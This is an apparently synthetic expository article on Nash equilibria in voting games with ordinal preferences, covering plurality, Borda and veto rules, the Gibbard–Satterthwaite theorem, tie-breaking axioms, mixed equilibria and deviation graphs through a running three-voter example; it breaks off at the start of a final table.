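# Nash equilibria of voting games with ordinal preferences

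## How a voting rule becomes a game

A voting game models an election in which each voter chooses her ballot with the result in mind. The voters are the players, the ballots open to them are their strategies, and the voting rule determines the winner for every combination of ballots. Each voter ranks the possible winners from best to worst and cares only about where the winner falls in that ranking. The model draws on social choice theory, which studies ways of reaching a group decision from individual preferences, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its central concept, taken from game theory, is the pure Nash equilibrium, a combination of ballots from which no voter can get a winner she prefers by changing only her own ballot.

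In an ordinary election, a supporter of a small party who expects it to lose may vote for the less bad of two large ones. Her ballot then differs from her preferences, and whether it was a sensible choice depends on how everyone else voted. Her ballot looks the same as a sincere voter's, so any analysis of her behaviour has to treat her preferences and her ballot separately.

### Rankings, ballots and pairwise majorities

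An election has a finite set of voters and a finite set of alternatives, the options or candidates they choose among. Each voter has a true ranking, a strict order of the alternatives with no ties. There are *m*! possible rankings of *m* alternatives, so three alternatives have six. The usual shorthand lists the alternatives from best to worst, so *acb* means *a* first, *c* second and *b* last.

One small election will serve as the example throughout. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, uses it to introduce voting games. There are three voters and three alternatives:

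| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | b |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | b | a |

These rankings are ordinal, meaning they give the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength. Voter 1's ranking is *acb* whether she thinks *c* is almost as good as *a* or barely better than *b*.

A ballot is what a voter submits, which is a full ranking under some rules and a single alternative under others. A ballot profile lists one ballot for each voter. In the truthful profile, every voter submits her true ranking, or just her top alternative if ballots hold only one.

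The rankings also let us compare two alternatives without a voting rule, by counting how many voters put the first above the second. In the example, voters 2 and 3 put both *b* and *c* above *a*, so *a* loses to each by two to one. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *c* to *b*, so *c* beats *b* by the same margin. The Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French theorist, is the alternative that beats every other, here *c*, and the Condorcet loser is the one that loses to every other, here *a*. An election can lack a Condorcet winner. If the three rankings were *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, then *a* would beat *b*, *b* would beat *c* and *c* would beat *a*, each by two to one.

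### Four rules, and what to do about ties

Four voting rules come up repeatedly in this subject, and they differ only in how many points an alternative earns for each position on a ballot.

- Plurality: one point for first place, nothing for the rest.
- Veto: one point for every place except the last, which amounts to each voter voting against one alternative.
- Borda, after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda: with *m* alternatives, *m* − 1 points for first place, *m* − 2 for second, and so on down to zero.
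- *k*-approval: one point for each of the top *k* places. Plurality is the case *k* = 1, and veto is the case *k* = *m* − 1.

If the three voters submit their true rankings, the points come out as follows.

| Rule | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1 | 1 | 1 | three-way tie |
| Veto (here also 2-approval) | 1 | 2 | 3 | c |
| Borda | 2 | 3 | 4 | c |

The tie in the first row has to be dealt with before the rule can define a game. Grossi defines a social choice function as returning a set of alternatives, which has several members when there is a tie, and calls the function resolute if the set always has exactly one member. Meir (2016), in *Manipulation and Strategic Voting*, uses "social choice function" only for the resolute kind. Here, too, the term means a rule that assigns one winner to every ballot profile, with any tie already settled.

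A single winner matters because a voter's ranking of the alternatives does not determine how she ranks ties. Suppose voter 1, whose ranking is *acb*, compares a tie between *a* and *b* with an outright win for *c*. She prefers the tie if she judges it by its best member, but prefers *c* if she judges the tie by its worst. Her ranking alone therefore does not determine whether she would want to change her ballot.

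The simplest way to break ties is with a fixed order, and the three-voter example uses alphabetical order. This rule no longer treats the alternatives equally, because with three voters *a* can win with one vote, while *b* and *c* always need two.

### Players, strategies, outcomes and preferences

The players are the voters, and each voter's strategies are the ballots she may cast. With three alternatives, she can choose among six rankings under Borda and three names under plurality. The outcome function is the social choice function, which assigns a winner to every ballot profile. Each player also has a true ranking, which determines which of any two winners she prefers. Grossi's game $G$ consists of the voters $N$, the alternatives $A$, the set $\mathcal{L}(A)^n$ of all profiles of ranking ballots, the list $\mathbf{P}$ of true rankings, and the outcome function $f$. Under plurality, single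 names can replace the ranking ballots.

Most textbook games have numerical payoffs, but here each voter's ranking of the alternatives is enough. A voter who considers changing her ballot while the others stay fixed compares one certain winner with another, so she needs to know only which she prefers. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016) uses 3 for a voter's best winner, 2 for the next and 1 for the worst, but any three decreasing numbers would represent the same preferences. Strength of preference would matter if the rule chose the winner by lottery, since a voter might then have to choose between a gamble on her best and worst alternatives and the certainty of the middle one.

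The voters' true rankings are a fixed part of the game, and the ballots are the strategies they choose. The two are easy to confuse under Borda, where both are orders such as *acb*. Voter 1's true ranking is *acb* in every ballot profile, including those in which she votes for *b*. If her insincere ballot helps *b* to win, she still counts that as her worst result. The truthful profile is one ballot profile among many, and the voters need not start or end there.

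### The game form

Without the true rankings, what remains of the game is a game form: the rule and the available ballots, and no preferences. The term owes its place in voting theory to the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, who described a game form as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, sets out the formal version. Each player *i* has a set of strategies $S_i$, there is a set $X$ of possible outcomes, and the game form is a function

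$$g : S_1 \times S_2 \times \dots \times S_n \to X.$$

A game form by itself contains no honest strategies. The strategies could be coloured buttons, and nothing in a table from buttons to winners would mark the green one as the sincere choice for somebody who likes *a*. Honesty enters with a further function for each voter, $\sigma_i$, which maps every ranking she might have to the strategy that honestly represents it. Under plurality, $\sigma_i$ picks out the top of the ranking. If everyone with rankings $P_1, \dots, P_n$ acts honestly, the winner is

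$$v(P_1, \dots, P_n) = g(\sigma_1(P_1), \dots, \sigma_n(P_n)).$$

Gibbard used the term "voting scheme" for a function like *v* that maps rankings directly to a winner. A voter manipulates the scheme when, by misrepresenting her ranking, she gets a winner she prefers to the one her true ranking would have produced.

In an example from Meir and colleagues, whether truthful voting is an equilibrium depends on how one voter ranks the two alternatives she did not vote for. The election is by plurality, with 7 votes for *a*, 9 for *b* and 3 for *c* already cast. Two voters remain, voter 1 with a weight of 3 and voter 2 with a weight of 4. Voter 1 likes *a* best and voter 2 likes *c* best, so if both are truthful the totals are 10, 9 and 7, and *a* wins. If voter 2's full ranking is *cab*, she has no reason to change her ballot, because she cannot make *c* win and *a* is her second choice. If her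 ranking is *cba*, *a* is the worst result for her, and she can elect *b* by switching to it, which raises its total to 13. The truthful profile is then no longer an equilibrium, although the game form, the truthful ballots and the truthful winner are the same in both cases.

Gibbard needed the distinction to prove that a voting rule can almost never give every voter a dominant strategy, meaning one that serves her at least as well as any other whatever the others do. Under such a rule, no voter would need to guess at anyone else's ballot. Gibbard's theorem covers game forms without chance that have at least three possible outcomes. If every player in such a game form has a dominant strategy for every ranking she might hold, then one player is a dictator, meaning that for each outcome she has a strategy that brings it about regardless of the others. It follows that a voting scheme with three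 or more possible winners is either dictatorial or open to manipulation. Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1975, and the result is now named after both men. With only two alternatives, majority rule avoids the problem, because voting for the one you like less can never help the other.

### Farquharson's theory of voting

The philosopher Michael Dummett and the young theorist Robin Farquharson had put forward the conjecture behind the theorem earlier, in a 1961 paper, where they thought it unlikely that any voting procedure could always make insincere voting pointless. Farquharson had already published his equilibrium concept in French in 1955, as Salles recounts in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*. In *An Interview with Michael Dummett*, a 2004 conversation with Fara and Salles, Dummett credited Farquharson with the technical machinery of the joint paper. He also admitted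 that he had never tried to prove the conjecture because he thought it far too hard.

Robin Farquharson (1969), in *Theory of voting*, then gave the subject its first book-length treatment as a branch of game theory, using only ordinal preferences, the restriction that defines the games described here. Farquharson also studied what was later called sophisticated voting, in which voters depart from their sincere ballots because they anticipate how others will sensibly vote, and sketched in an appendix an equilibrium that would withstand defections by groups of voters. Felsenthal, Rapoport and Maoz (1988), in *Tacit co-operation in three-alternative non-cooperative voting games*, point out that Farquharson's model of sophisticated voting assumes that everyone's ranking is common knowledge and that voters cannot communicate. They tested it and a rival model in experiments and found both inadequate.

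Dummett and Farquharson defined preferences over "situations", their word for complete courses of the voting, so a voter could want a candidate to win, but not narrowly. Modern voting games normally define preferences over winners only, so a voter is indifferent between a landslide and a one-vote victory by the same candidate, and attaches no value to having voted sincerely.

The case that prompted Farquharson's book comes from the Roman senate. A consul had died, either by suicide or at the hands of his freedmen. Nobody knew which, and the senators had to choose between acquitting the freedmen (*a*), banishing them (*b*) and putting them to death (*c*). In Grossi's stylised numbers, 102 senators rank the options *abc*, 101 rank them *bac* and 100 rank them *cba*. The usual procedure was to vote first on guilt and then on the penalty. With sincere votes, acquittal would have failed by 201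 to 102, and banishment would then have beaten death by 203 to 100. Pliny, who presided and wanted an acquittal, demanded a single plurality vote on all three options. In Gibbard's terms, he changed the game form but not the rankings. Sincere votes would now have acquitted the freedmen with 102 votes, but the senators who favoured death voted for banishment, which won with 201.

### The three-voter example in full

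Three voters with six possible rankings each can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles of ranking ballots. Under plurality, most of these are duplicates. Only the top of a ballot earns a point, so *abc* and *acb* each count as one vote for *a*. Each of the three possible votes stands for two rankings, so each profile of votes stands for 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles of rankings, and the 216 profiles reduce to 27. The reduction loses nothing relevant to the outcome, because a voter can never change the winner by swapping the second and third places on her ballot.

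The same shortcut would fail under Borda, where a voter can change the winner without changing her top alternative. In an election from Meir's notes, two voters submit *bacd* and the third submits *abcd*, so *b* beats *a* by 8 points to 7. If the third voter submits *acdb* instead, *b* drops to 6 points and *a* wins with 7.

However, plurality restricts only the ballots. Voter 1 still prefers *c* to *b* and judges the results accordingly, although no plurality ballot lets her express this preference.

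Any alternative with at least two of the three plurality votes wins. If all three votes differ, the alphabetical tie-break elects *a*. The tables below give the winner for all 27 ballot profiles, with one table for each possible vote by voter 3.

**Voter 3 votes a**

| | Voter 2: a | Voter 2: b | Voter 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1: a** | a | a | a |
| **Voter 1: b** | a | b | a |
| **Voter 1: c** | a | a | c |

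**Voter 3 votes b**

| | Voter 2: a | Voter 2: b | Voter 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1: a** | a | b | a |
| **Voter 1: b** | b | b | b |
| **Voter 1: c** | a | b | c |

**Voter 3 votes c**

| | Voter 2: a | Voter 2: b | Voter 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1: a** | a | a | c |
| **Voter 1: b** | a | b | c |
| **Voter 1: c** | c | c | c |

Each alternative gets at least two votes in seven of the 27 profiles. In the other six, all the votes differ and *a* wins, so *a* wins in 13 profiles, and *b* and *c* win in seven each.

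The tables show only the game form, which does not depend on the voters' preferences. There are 216 ways to assign a true ranking to each of the three voters, so this game form gives 216 different games. The example is the game in which the true rankings are *acb*, *bca* and *cba*.

Given those rankings, the tables illustrate Gibbard's theorem. Voter 3 ranks the alternatives *cba*. If voter 1 votes *a* and voter 2 votes *b*, a vote by voter 3 for her favourite, *c*, elects *a*, her worst, while a vote for *b* elects *b*, so *b* is the better ballot. If voter 2 votes *c* instead, a vote for *c* by voter 3 elects *c* and a vote for *b* elects *a*. No single ballot is best for her in both cases. Voter 1 does have a ballot that is always best, because the tie-break favours her favourite, *a*. In every column of every table, voting *a* gives her a winner at least as good as either other ballot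 does. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only that every voter has such a ballot whatever her ranking.

In the third table, the truthful profile is the cell where voter 1 votes *a*, voter 2 votes *b* and voter 3 votes *c*. Each candidate gets one vote, and the tie-break elects *a*, the Condorcet loser, which two of the three voters rank last. Truthful ballots would have elected the Condorcet winner, *c*, under veto or Borda.

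## Profitable deviations, best responses and pure Nash equilibrium

In the truthful profile of the three-voter example, *a* wins although voters 2 and 3 both rank it last. If voter 2 votes for *c* instead while the others keep their ballots, *c* wins with two votes, and she prefers *c* to *a*. Her switch is a profitable deviation, meaning a change to one voter's ballot, with the others fixed, that produces a winner that voter truly prefers.

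To write this down for any rule, let $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ be a ballot profile and $s_{-i}$ the ballots of everyone except voter *i*. Let $f$ be the social choice function, and let $x \succ_i y$ mean that voter *i* truly ranks *x* above *y*. Replacing $s_i$ with another ballot $t_i$ is a profitable deviation for voter *i* when

$$f(t_i, s_{-i}) \succ_i f(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

A ballot profile is a pure Nash equilibrium when no voter has a profitable deviation from it. "Pure" means that each voter chooses one ballot instead of randomizing.

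The definition covers only deviations by one voter at a time. Voter 3 also has a profitable deviation from the truthful profile, the vote for *b* described in the previous section. If voters 2 and 3 both switched, the votes would be *a*, *c* and *b*, and *a* would win again. Each switch therefore benefits the voter who makes it only if the other voter doesn't switch, but either one is enough to show that the truthful profile is not an equilibrium.

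### The winners a voter can obtain

Against fixed ballots, a voter's own ballot matters only through the winner it produces. Her obtainable winners are

$$O_i(s_{-i}) = \{\, f(t, s_{-i}) : t \text{ is a ballot open to voter } i \,\}.$$

With the other ballots fixed, a voter's obtainable winners are the candidates she can elect by some choice of ballot. They always include the current winner, because she can keep her ballot. A best response is a ballot that elects her favourite obtainable winner. She has a profitable deviation exactly when she prefers some obtainable winner to the current one. A ballot profile is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when the current winner is every voter's favourite among her own obtainable winners.

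This shortens the checking, since a Borda voter with five alternatives has 120 ballots but at most five winners to compare. Under plurality, nobody needs to go through the ballots. The other voters' votes and the tie-break determine a leader. Voter *i* can elect the leader by voting for it, and she can elect any alternative that one extra vote would put ahead of the leader. A vote for anything else leaves the leader in place.

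Here is the check for the truthful profile (*a*, *b*, *c*) and the profile (*a*, *b*, *b*), each listing the votes of voters 1, 2 and 3 in order.

| Profile and winner | Voter (true ranking) | Others' votes | Obtainable winners | Her favourite among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c) elects a | 1 (acb) | b, c | a, b, c | a |
| | 2 (bca) | a, c | a, c | c |
| | 3 (cba) | a, b | a, b | b |
| (a, b, b) elects b | 1 (acb) | b, b | b | b |
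| | 2 (bca) | a, b | a, b | b |
| | 3 (cba) | a, b | a, b | b |

In the truthful profile, voter 2 faces one vote for *a* and one for *c*. If she votes for *b*, all three candidates tie and *a* wins the tie-break, but if she votes for *c*, *c* wins with two votes. She cannot elect her favourite, *b*, so *c* is the best result she can get. Voter 3 is in the same position with *b* and *c* exchanged.

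The profile (*a*, *b*, *b*) is an equilibrium because no voter can gain by deviating. Voter 1 ranks *b* last, but she is not pivotal, since *b* already has two votes and wins whatever she does. Voter 3 would rather have *c*, but if she votes for it, the three-way tie returns and elects *a*. The profile elects *b* even though two of the three voters prefer *c* to *b*. In another equilibrium, voters 2 and 3 both vote for *c*, and neither can gain by switching. The deviation graph in the next section shows all the equilibria.

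A voter can have several best responses. In (*a*, *b*, *b*), all three of voter 1's ballots are best responses, since they all elect *b*. In (*b*, *a*, *b*), voter 1 can elect her favourite, *a*, either by voting for it or by voting for *c*, which creates a three-way tie that *a* wins. *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2010) uses "best reply" more narrowly, for a best response that is a vote for the resulting winner, which makes the best reply unique. Here "best response" has its usual, wider sense.

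To find her best response, a voter needs to know the others' ballots but not their rankings, and under plurality the vote totals are enough. She rarely knows even the totals before she votes. Grossi argues that it is reasonable to assume she has this information in small committees and in elections with good opinion polls. Elsewhere he defends the assumption as a worst case, because the designer of a voting rule can't tell how much a would-be manipulator will know.

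Real voters often miss their best responses. Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026), in *Nash without Numbers*, examined 115 elections from an online experiment with 460 participants. Each group of four elected one member to take a quiz, and the score determined the whole group's pay. Participants ranked the other three members and stated, from 0 to 10, how willing they were to lead. The rankings then decided a runoff between the two most willing. Each participant separately reported whom she wanted as leader. Judged by these reported preferences, about 30% of the elections were in equilibrium, and in the rest at least one participant had an incentive to deviate. The researchers took this as a sign that people were not voting optimally for their stated preferences. But a participant who reasoned well could also have missed her best response by guessing wrongly about the others' ballots, and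 the figure does not distinguish this from poor reasoning.

### Manipulation and strategy-proofness

Unlike a manipulation, a profitable deviation does not have to start from a truthful ballot. Suppose the votes are *c*, *b* and *b*, so that *b* wins. Voter 3 is voting insincerely, since her ranking is *cba*. If she switches to *c*, it wins with two votes, so her profitable deviation is to vote truthfully. Voting for *b* was her best response in (*a*, *b*, *b*), where voter 1 voted for *a*.

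Meir and colleagues (2010) define a manipulation as a profitable deviation from the truthful profile. A set of true rankings is then open to manipulation exactly when its truthful profile is not an equilibrium. A rule is strategy-proof if no set of rankings is open to manipulation, that is, if the truthful profile is an equilibrium for every set of true rankings.

The words "for every" matter because a truthful profile can be an equilibrium under some rankings but not under others that produce the same ballots, as the weighted election in the previous section showed. The same is true of the three-voter game form. If voter 2's ranking were *bac* and voter 3's were *cab*, neither would want to leave the truthful profile.

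If honest voting is an equilibrium for every set of rankings, as it is under a strategy-proof rule, then it is also a dominant strategy. Suppose a voter has some ranking and the others submit any ballots, honest or not. In some possible electorate, she has the same ranking and those ballots are the others' honest ones. Honest voting is an equilibrium there, so she cannot gain by changing her honest ballot. The winners she can obtain depend only on the ballots the others submit, so she cannot gain in her actual electorate either. Her honest ballot is therefore a best response to every combination of the others' ballots. The argument requires every available ballot to be the honest one for some ranking, as is the case when voters submit rankings or single names.

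The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the previous section introduced through dominant strategies, can also be stated in terms of equilibria. If at least three alternatives can win and the rule is not dictatorial, then for some combination of voters' true rankings, the truthful profile is not an equilibrium.

Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg found a proof that works entirely with the winners a voter can obtain. Suppose two voters submit rankings under a strategy-proof rule, and each of three or more alternatives can win. Voter 2's menu is the set of winners she can obtain once voter 1 has submitted a ballot. Because the rule is strategy-proof, voter 2's honest ballot always elects her favourite from the menu.

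1. Voter 1's favourite, *x*, is always on the menu. Some pair of ballots elects *x*. Against voter 2's ballot in that pair, voter 1 can obtain *x*, so her honest ballot must obtain it too. Voter 2 can therefore elect *x* against voter 1's honest ballot.
2. The menu depends only on which alternative voter 1 puts first. Suppose two of her ballots both put *x* first, but only one of them leaves *z* on the menu. If voter 2 ranks *z* first and *x* second, *z* wins against that ballot and *x* wins against the other. A voter 1 who honestly holds the first ranking would gain by submitting the second.
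3. The menu is either *x* alone or everything. Suppose it contains *y* but lacks *z*. Let voter 1 rank *x* first and *z* above *y*, and let voter 2 rank *z* first and *y* second. Then *y* wins. If voter 1 copies voter 2's ballot, *z* is on the menu and wins, and she prefers it to *y*.
4. The menu is of the same kind whatever voter 1's favourite is. Suppose it were *x* alone when she puts *x* first, and everything when she puts *y* first. Let her rank *y* first, *x* second and *z* lower, and let voter 2 rank *z* first. Then *z* wins, and voter 1 would gain by putting *x* on top.

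If the menu always has one member, voter 1's favourite always wins, so she is a dictator. If it always contains every alternative, voter 2 is the dictator. The result extends to any number of voters by induction. Each contradiction in the proof is a profitable deviation from a truthful profile, so the proof gives the rankings at which truthful voting is not an equilibrium.

The theorem guarantees at least one set of rankings at which some voter gains by voting untruthfully, but it does not show how common such sets are. It also does not imply that the voting game lacks equilibria. In the three-voter example, the truthful profile is not an equilibrium, but (*a*, *b*, *b*) is. The theorem assumes that voters may have any rankings, and its conclusion can fail when rankings are restricted. Grossi presents the best-known example, which goes back to Duncan Black's work of 1948. Suppose the alternatives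 lie on a line and each voter likes an alternative less the further it lies from her favourite on either side. With an odd number of voters, the rule that elects the median favourite is then strategy-proof.

The rankings in the three-voter example fit this pattern if the line runs *a*, *c*, *b*. The voters' favourites are *a*, *b* and *c*, so the median is *c*, the Condorcet winner. Voter 1 could move the median only towards *b*, and voter 2 only towards *a*, in each case the alternative she likes least. Voter 3 already has her favourite. Naming her favourite is therefore a dominant strategy for each voter. Other equilibria remain despite strategy-proofness. For example, if all three voters name *a*, no single change moves the median, so this is also an equilibrium, and it elects the Condorcet loser.

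### What rankings are enough for

A ranking is enough for a voter who compares one certain winner with another. More generally, *Representing Strategic Games and Their Equilibria in Many-Valued Logics* (Běhounek, Cintula and colleagues, 2016) states that if each player's payoffs are transformed by a function that never reverses their order, every pure equilibrium remains an equilibrium. New equilibria can appear if the function erases a difference. For example, if voter 2 came to regard *c* as no better than *a*, and voter 3 came to regard *b* as no better than *a*, neither would have a reason to leave the truthful profile. A function that keeps every strict preference strict leaves the set of pure equilibria unchanged.

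A pure equilibrium also remains an equilibrium when voters can randomise over their ballots. If the other ballots are fixed, a voter who randomises gets a lottery over the winners she can obtain, and no such lottery is better for her than her favourite among them, whatever her utilities. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) uses the term "ordinal Nash equilibrium" for a profile that is an equilibrium under every utility function that fits the players' rankings, and notes that many games have none. In a voting game with a single certain winner, every pure equilibrium is an ordinal Nash equilibrium.

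Once several voters randomise, their exact utilities matter. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a voter's ballots, and a mixed Nash equilibrium is a combination of mixed strategies in which no voter can raise her expected utility by changing her own strategy. To see the effect, fix voter 1's vote at *a*, which is a best response for her whatever the others do, and let voters 2 and 3 each choose between *b* and *c*.

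| | Voter 3: b | Voter 3: c |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 2: b** | b | a |
| **Voter 2: c** | a | c |

Both voters want to avoid *a*, and they disagree about which of the other two should win. Give each of them a utility of 1 for her favourite, 0 for *a*, and *m* for her second choice, with *m* between 0 and 1. If voter 3 votes for *b* with probability *q*, voter 2 expects *q* from voting for *b* and (1 − *q*)*m* from voting for *c*. She is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, which gives

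$$q = \frac{m}{1+m}.$$

By the same reasoning voter 2 votes for *c* with probability *m*/(1 + *m*). So each votes for her second choice with that probability, and *a* wins whenever their votes differ, with probability

$$\frac{1+m^2}{(1+m)^2}.$$

If *m* is 0.5, each votes for her second choice with probability 1/3, and *a* wins with probability 5/9. If *m* is 0.9, each votes for her second choice with probability 9/19, and *a* wins with probability 181/361, just over a half. The equilibria differ although the rankings are the same. The mix of 1/3 and 2/3 is not an equilibrium when *m* is 0.9. Voter 2 would expect 1/3 from a vote for *b* and 0.6 from a vote for *c*, so she would always vote for *c*.

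This equilibrium is also bad for the two voters who create it. At *m* = 0.5, each has an expected utility of 1/3, less than the 0.5 she would get if they agreed on her second choice. Because they fail to coordinate, the alternative they both rank last often wins.

Běhounek and colleagues note that multiplying a player's utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the mixed equilibria. Such a change cannot turn the values 1, 0.5 and 0 into 1, 0.9 and 0, because if it keeps 0 and 1 fixed, it also keeps every value between them fixed.

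In 2024 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer conjectured that mixed equilibria cannot be defined without numerical utilities. Gemp and colleagues offer a definition that needs only rankings. When a player's opponents randomise, she ranks her own options for each combination of choices they might make. Each ranking counts as a ballot, weighted by the probability of that combination, and a voting rule such as Borda picks her best response. They prove that equilibria in this sense exist under mild conditions on the voting rule.

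Under this method, with Borda as the rule in the small game above, voter 2's best ballot is *b* if voter 3 votes for *b* and *c* if voter 3 votes for *c*. Voter 2 therefore follows whichever vote is more likely, and in the only equilibrium where both voters randomise, each votes for *b* and *c* with equal probability. The method uses no numerical utilities, so the value *m* no longer matters, but the mix also no longer depends on voter 2's preference for *b* over *c*, because against either of voter 3's votes she is choosing between *a* and one other alternative, never between *b* and *c*. An expected-utility voter would behave this way only if she liked *b* and *c* equally.

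### When ties stay unbroken

Without the alphabetical tie-break, a rule can return a tied set, from which a lottery or some later procedure picks the winner. As the previous section noted, a voter's ranking does not always determine how she compares such sets. If she ranks the alternatives *abc*, she might or might not prefer {*b*} to {*a*, *c*}. Suppose a fair draw breaks the tie and she values *a*, *b* and *c* at 1, *m* and 0. The tie is then worth 0.5 to her, so she prefers {*b*} exactly when *m* is greater than 0.5.

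The simplest remedy is to assume that voters are what Grossi calls optimistic, judging a tied set by its best member, or pessimistic, judging it by its worst. A more cautious approach accepts only comparisons that follow from the ranking and a weak axiom. Meir and colleagues use three such axioms in *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting*.

- Kelly: one set is better than another if she prefers every member of the first to every member of the second. This makes no assumption about how ties are broken. Writers on strategy-proofness often use a slightly looser version, in which a member common to both sets does no harm.
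- Gärdenfors: a tied set improves when an alternative she prefers to all its members joins it, and it gets worse when one she likes less than all its members joins it. Together with Kelly's axiom, this suits a voter who believes that a fixed order breaks ties but does not know the order.
- Responsiveness: if she prefers *x* to *y*, then replacing *y* with *x* in a tied set improves it. Adding this axiom to the other two suits a voter who believes that a fair random draw breaks ties.

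The choice of axioms determines which ballot changes count as profitable deviations, as the following examples show for a voter with ranking *abc*.

| Change in the outcome | Kelly | Kelly and Gärdenfors | All three axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| {b} to {a} | profitable | profitable | profitable |
| {a, b, c} to {a} | undecided | profitable | profitable |
| {b, c} to {a, c} | undecided | undecided | profitable |
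| {a, c} to {b} | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| {a, b, c} to {b} | undecided | undecided | undecided |

The third row can arise in a plurality election with five voters. Suppose two of the others vote for *c*, one for *a* and one for *b*. If the voter votes for *b*, then *b* and *c* tie, and if she switches to *a*, then *a* and *c* tie. If a fair draw breaks ties, switching replaces a half chance of *b* with a half chance of *a*, and she cannot lose by it. If a fixed order that she does not know breaks ties, she can lose by switching. If the order is *b*, *c*, *a*, then *b* wins if she stays and *c* wins if she switches.

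Stochastic dominance expresses the fair-draw case in terms of probabilities. For a given voter, one lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every alternative *x*, it gives at least as high a probability of a winner she likes at least as much as *x*, and a higher probability for some *x*. This is equivalent to a higher expected utility under every utility function that fits her ranking. Meir and colleagues prove that, under plurality with random tie-breaking, the deviations that lead to a stochastically dominant lottery are exactly those that follow from the three axioms and transitivity. They also prove that Kelly and Gärdenfors alone correspond to "local dominance", which requires that a deviation never hurts the voter under any tie-breaking order and helps her under at least one.

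If the tie in the three-voter example is left unbroken, the truthful votes *a*, *b* and *c* return the set {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Voter 2, whose ranking is *bca*, can replace this three-way tie with a certain win for *c*, her second choice, but the axioms don't determine whether this is an improvement for her. Voter 3 faces the same uncertainty about *b*, and voter 1 about *c*. If voters deviate only when the axioms imply an improvement, the truthful profile becomes stable.

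With utilities of 1, *m* and 0, the tie is worth (1 + *m*)/3 to voter 2 and *c* is worth *m*, so she gains by switching when *m* is above 0.5. At *m* = 0.9, the profile is not a Nash equilibrium of the game with utilities, although it is stable under stochastic dominance. Meir and colleagues point out that both dominance tests can create extra stable profiles like this one. Under the strict form of Kelly's axiom alone, no plurality voter has a reason to move into or out of a tie. The treatment of ties also affects whether a series of deviations ends.

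Strategy-proofness also depends on which comparisons between lotteries are accepted, since fewer accepted comparisons mean fewer ways to manipulate. In *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that convert rankings into probabilities of winning. He compared lotteries by expected utility and found that every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over rules that either let only one voter affect the outcome or restrict the winner to two fixed alternatives. One example is to draw a ballot at random and elect its top choice. Nobody can gain by lying, since a voter's ballot matters only when it is drawn.

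More rules can be strategy-proof when they return sets without attaching probabilities and voters compare those sets by Kelly's cautious criterion. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) gives a condition under which a rule resists manipulation in Kelly's sense when rankings are strict. When voters may be indifferent between alternatives, however, *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, 2021) shows that every Kelly-strategyproof rule under which each alternative can be the sole winner includes the Condorcet loser among its winners for at least one set of rankings.

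## The graph of strategy profiles

Testing one ballot profile for profitable deviations shows whether that profile is an equilibrium. Testing all of them, and recording where each deviation leads, gives a directed graph that contains the whole solution of the game. The deviation graph has a node for every ballot profile. An arrow runs from profile $s$ to profile $t$ when some voter can turn $s$ into $t$ by changing only her own ballot, and she prefers the winner at $t$:

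$$s \to t \quad \text{when} \quad t = (t_i, s_{-i}) \ \text{ and } \ f(t) \succ_i f(s) \ \text{ for some voter } i.$$

The graph of strategy profiles has several names. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, calls it the improvement graph. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, call it the preference graph and mention "response graph" and "better-response graph" as alternatives. They also point out that the graph can be built directly from the description of a game, without inventing numerical payoffs, which suits voting games with ordinal preferences.

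A sink is a node with no arrow leaving it. The sinks of the deviation graph are the pure Nash equilibria, because an arrow leaves a profile exactly when some voter has a profitable deviation from it.

### What counts as an arrow

In the three-voter example under plurality, each of the 27 profiles has six neighbours, because each of the three voters could cast either of two other votes. That makes 81 pairs of neighbouring profiles. In 39 of them, both profiles elect the same alternative, so the voter whose ballot differs is indifferent and there is no arrow. Each of the other 42 pairs has one arrow, pointing to the profile whose winner that voter prefers.

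Biggar and Shames treat ties differently, drawing arcs in both directions when a player is indifferent between two neighbouring profiles. A pure equilibrium is then a sink only if every player would lose by changing her strategy. This matters little in a general game, since a tiny change to the payoffs would remove the ties. Such a change cannot remove the ties in a voting game, because two profiles that elect the same candidate are equally good for every voter, whatever her preferences. With arcs in both directions, the three-voter example would have no sinks, although it has five equilibria.

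Simultaneous changes are not arrows either, because equilibrium depends only on whether a voter can gain by changing their vote alone. Voters 2 and 3 gain nothing by leaving the truthful profile together, as the previous section showed. At (*a*, *a*, *a*), however, they could together elect *c*, which both prefer, though no voter can change the winner alone. *Reasoning about Social Choice and Games in Monadic Fixed-Point Logic* (Das, Ramanujam and Simon, 2019) extends the graph with arrows for groups of voters, and (*a*, *a*, *a*) is not a sink of that larger graph.

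### The three-voter example solved

Each voter accounts for 14 of the 42 arrows. Voter 1 has the ranking *acb*. If the other two cast the same vote, she cannot change the winner and has no arrows. If they vote *a* and *b*, she elects *b* by voting for it and *a* with either other vote, which gives two arrows away from *b*. If they vote *a* and *c*, she likewise has two arrows away from *c*. If they vote *b* and *c*, she elects whichever alternative she votes for, which gives arrows from *b* to *c*, from *b* to *a* and from *c* to *a*. Each mixed pair can occur in two ways, depending on who casts which vote, so the total is 2 × (2 + 2 + 3) = 14. The same count works for voters 2 and 3.

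The tables below show the whole graph. Each cell is a profile, and gives its winner and then the profiles its arrows lead to.

**Voter 1 votes a**

| | Voter 3: a | Voter 3: b | Voter 3: c |
|---|---|---|---|
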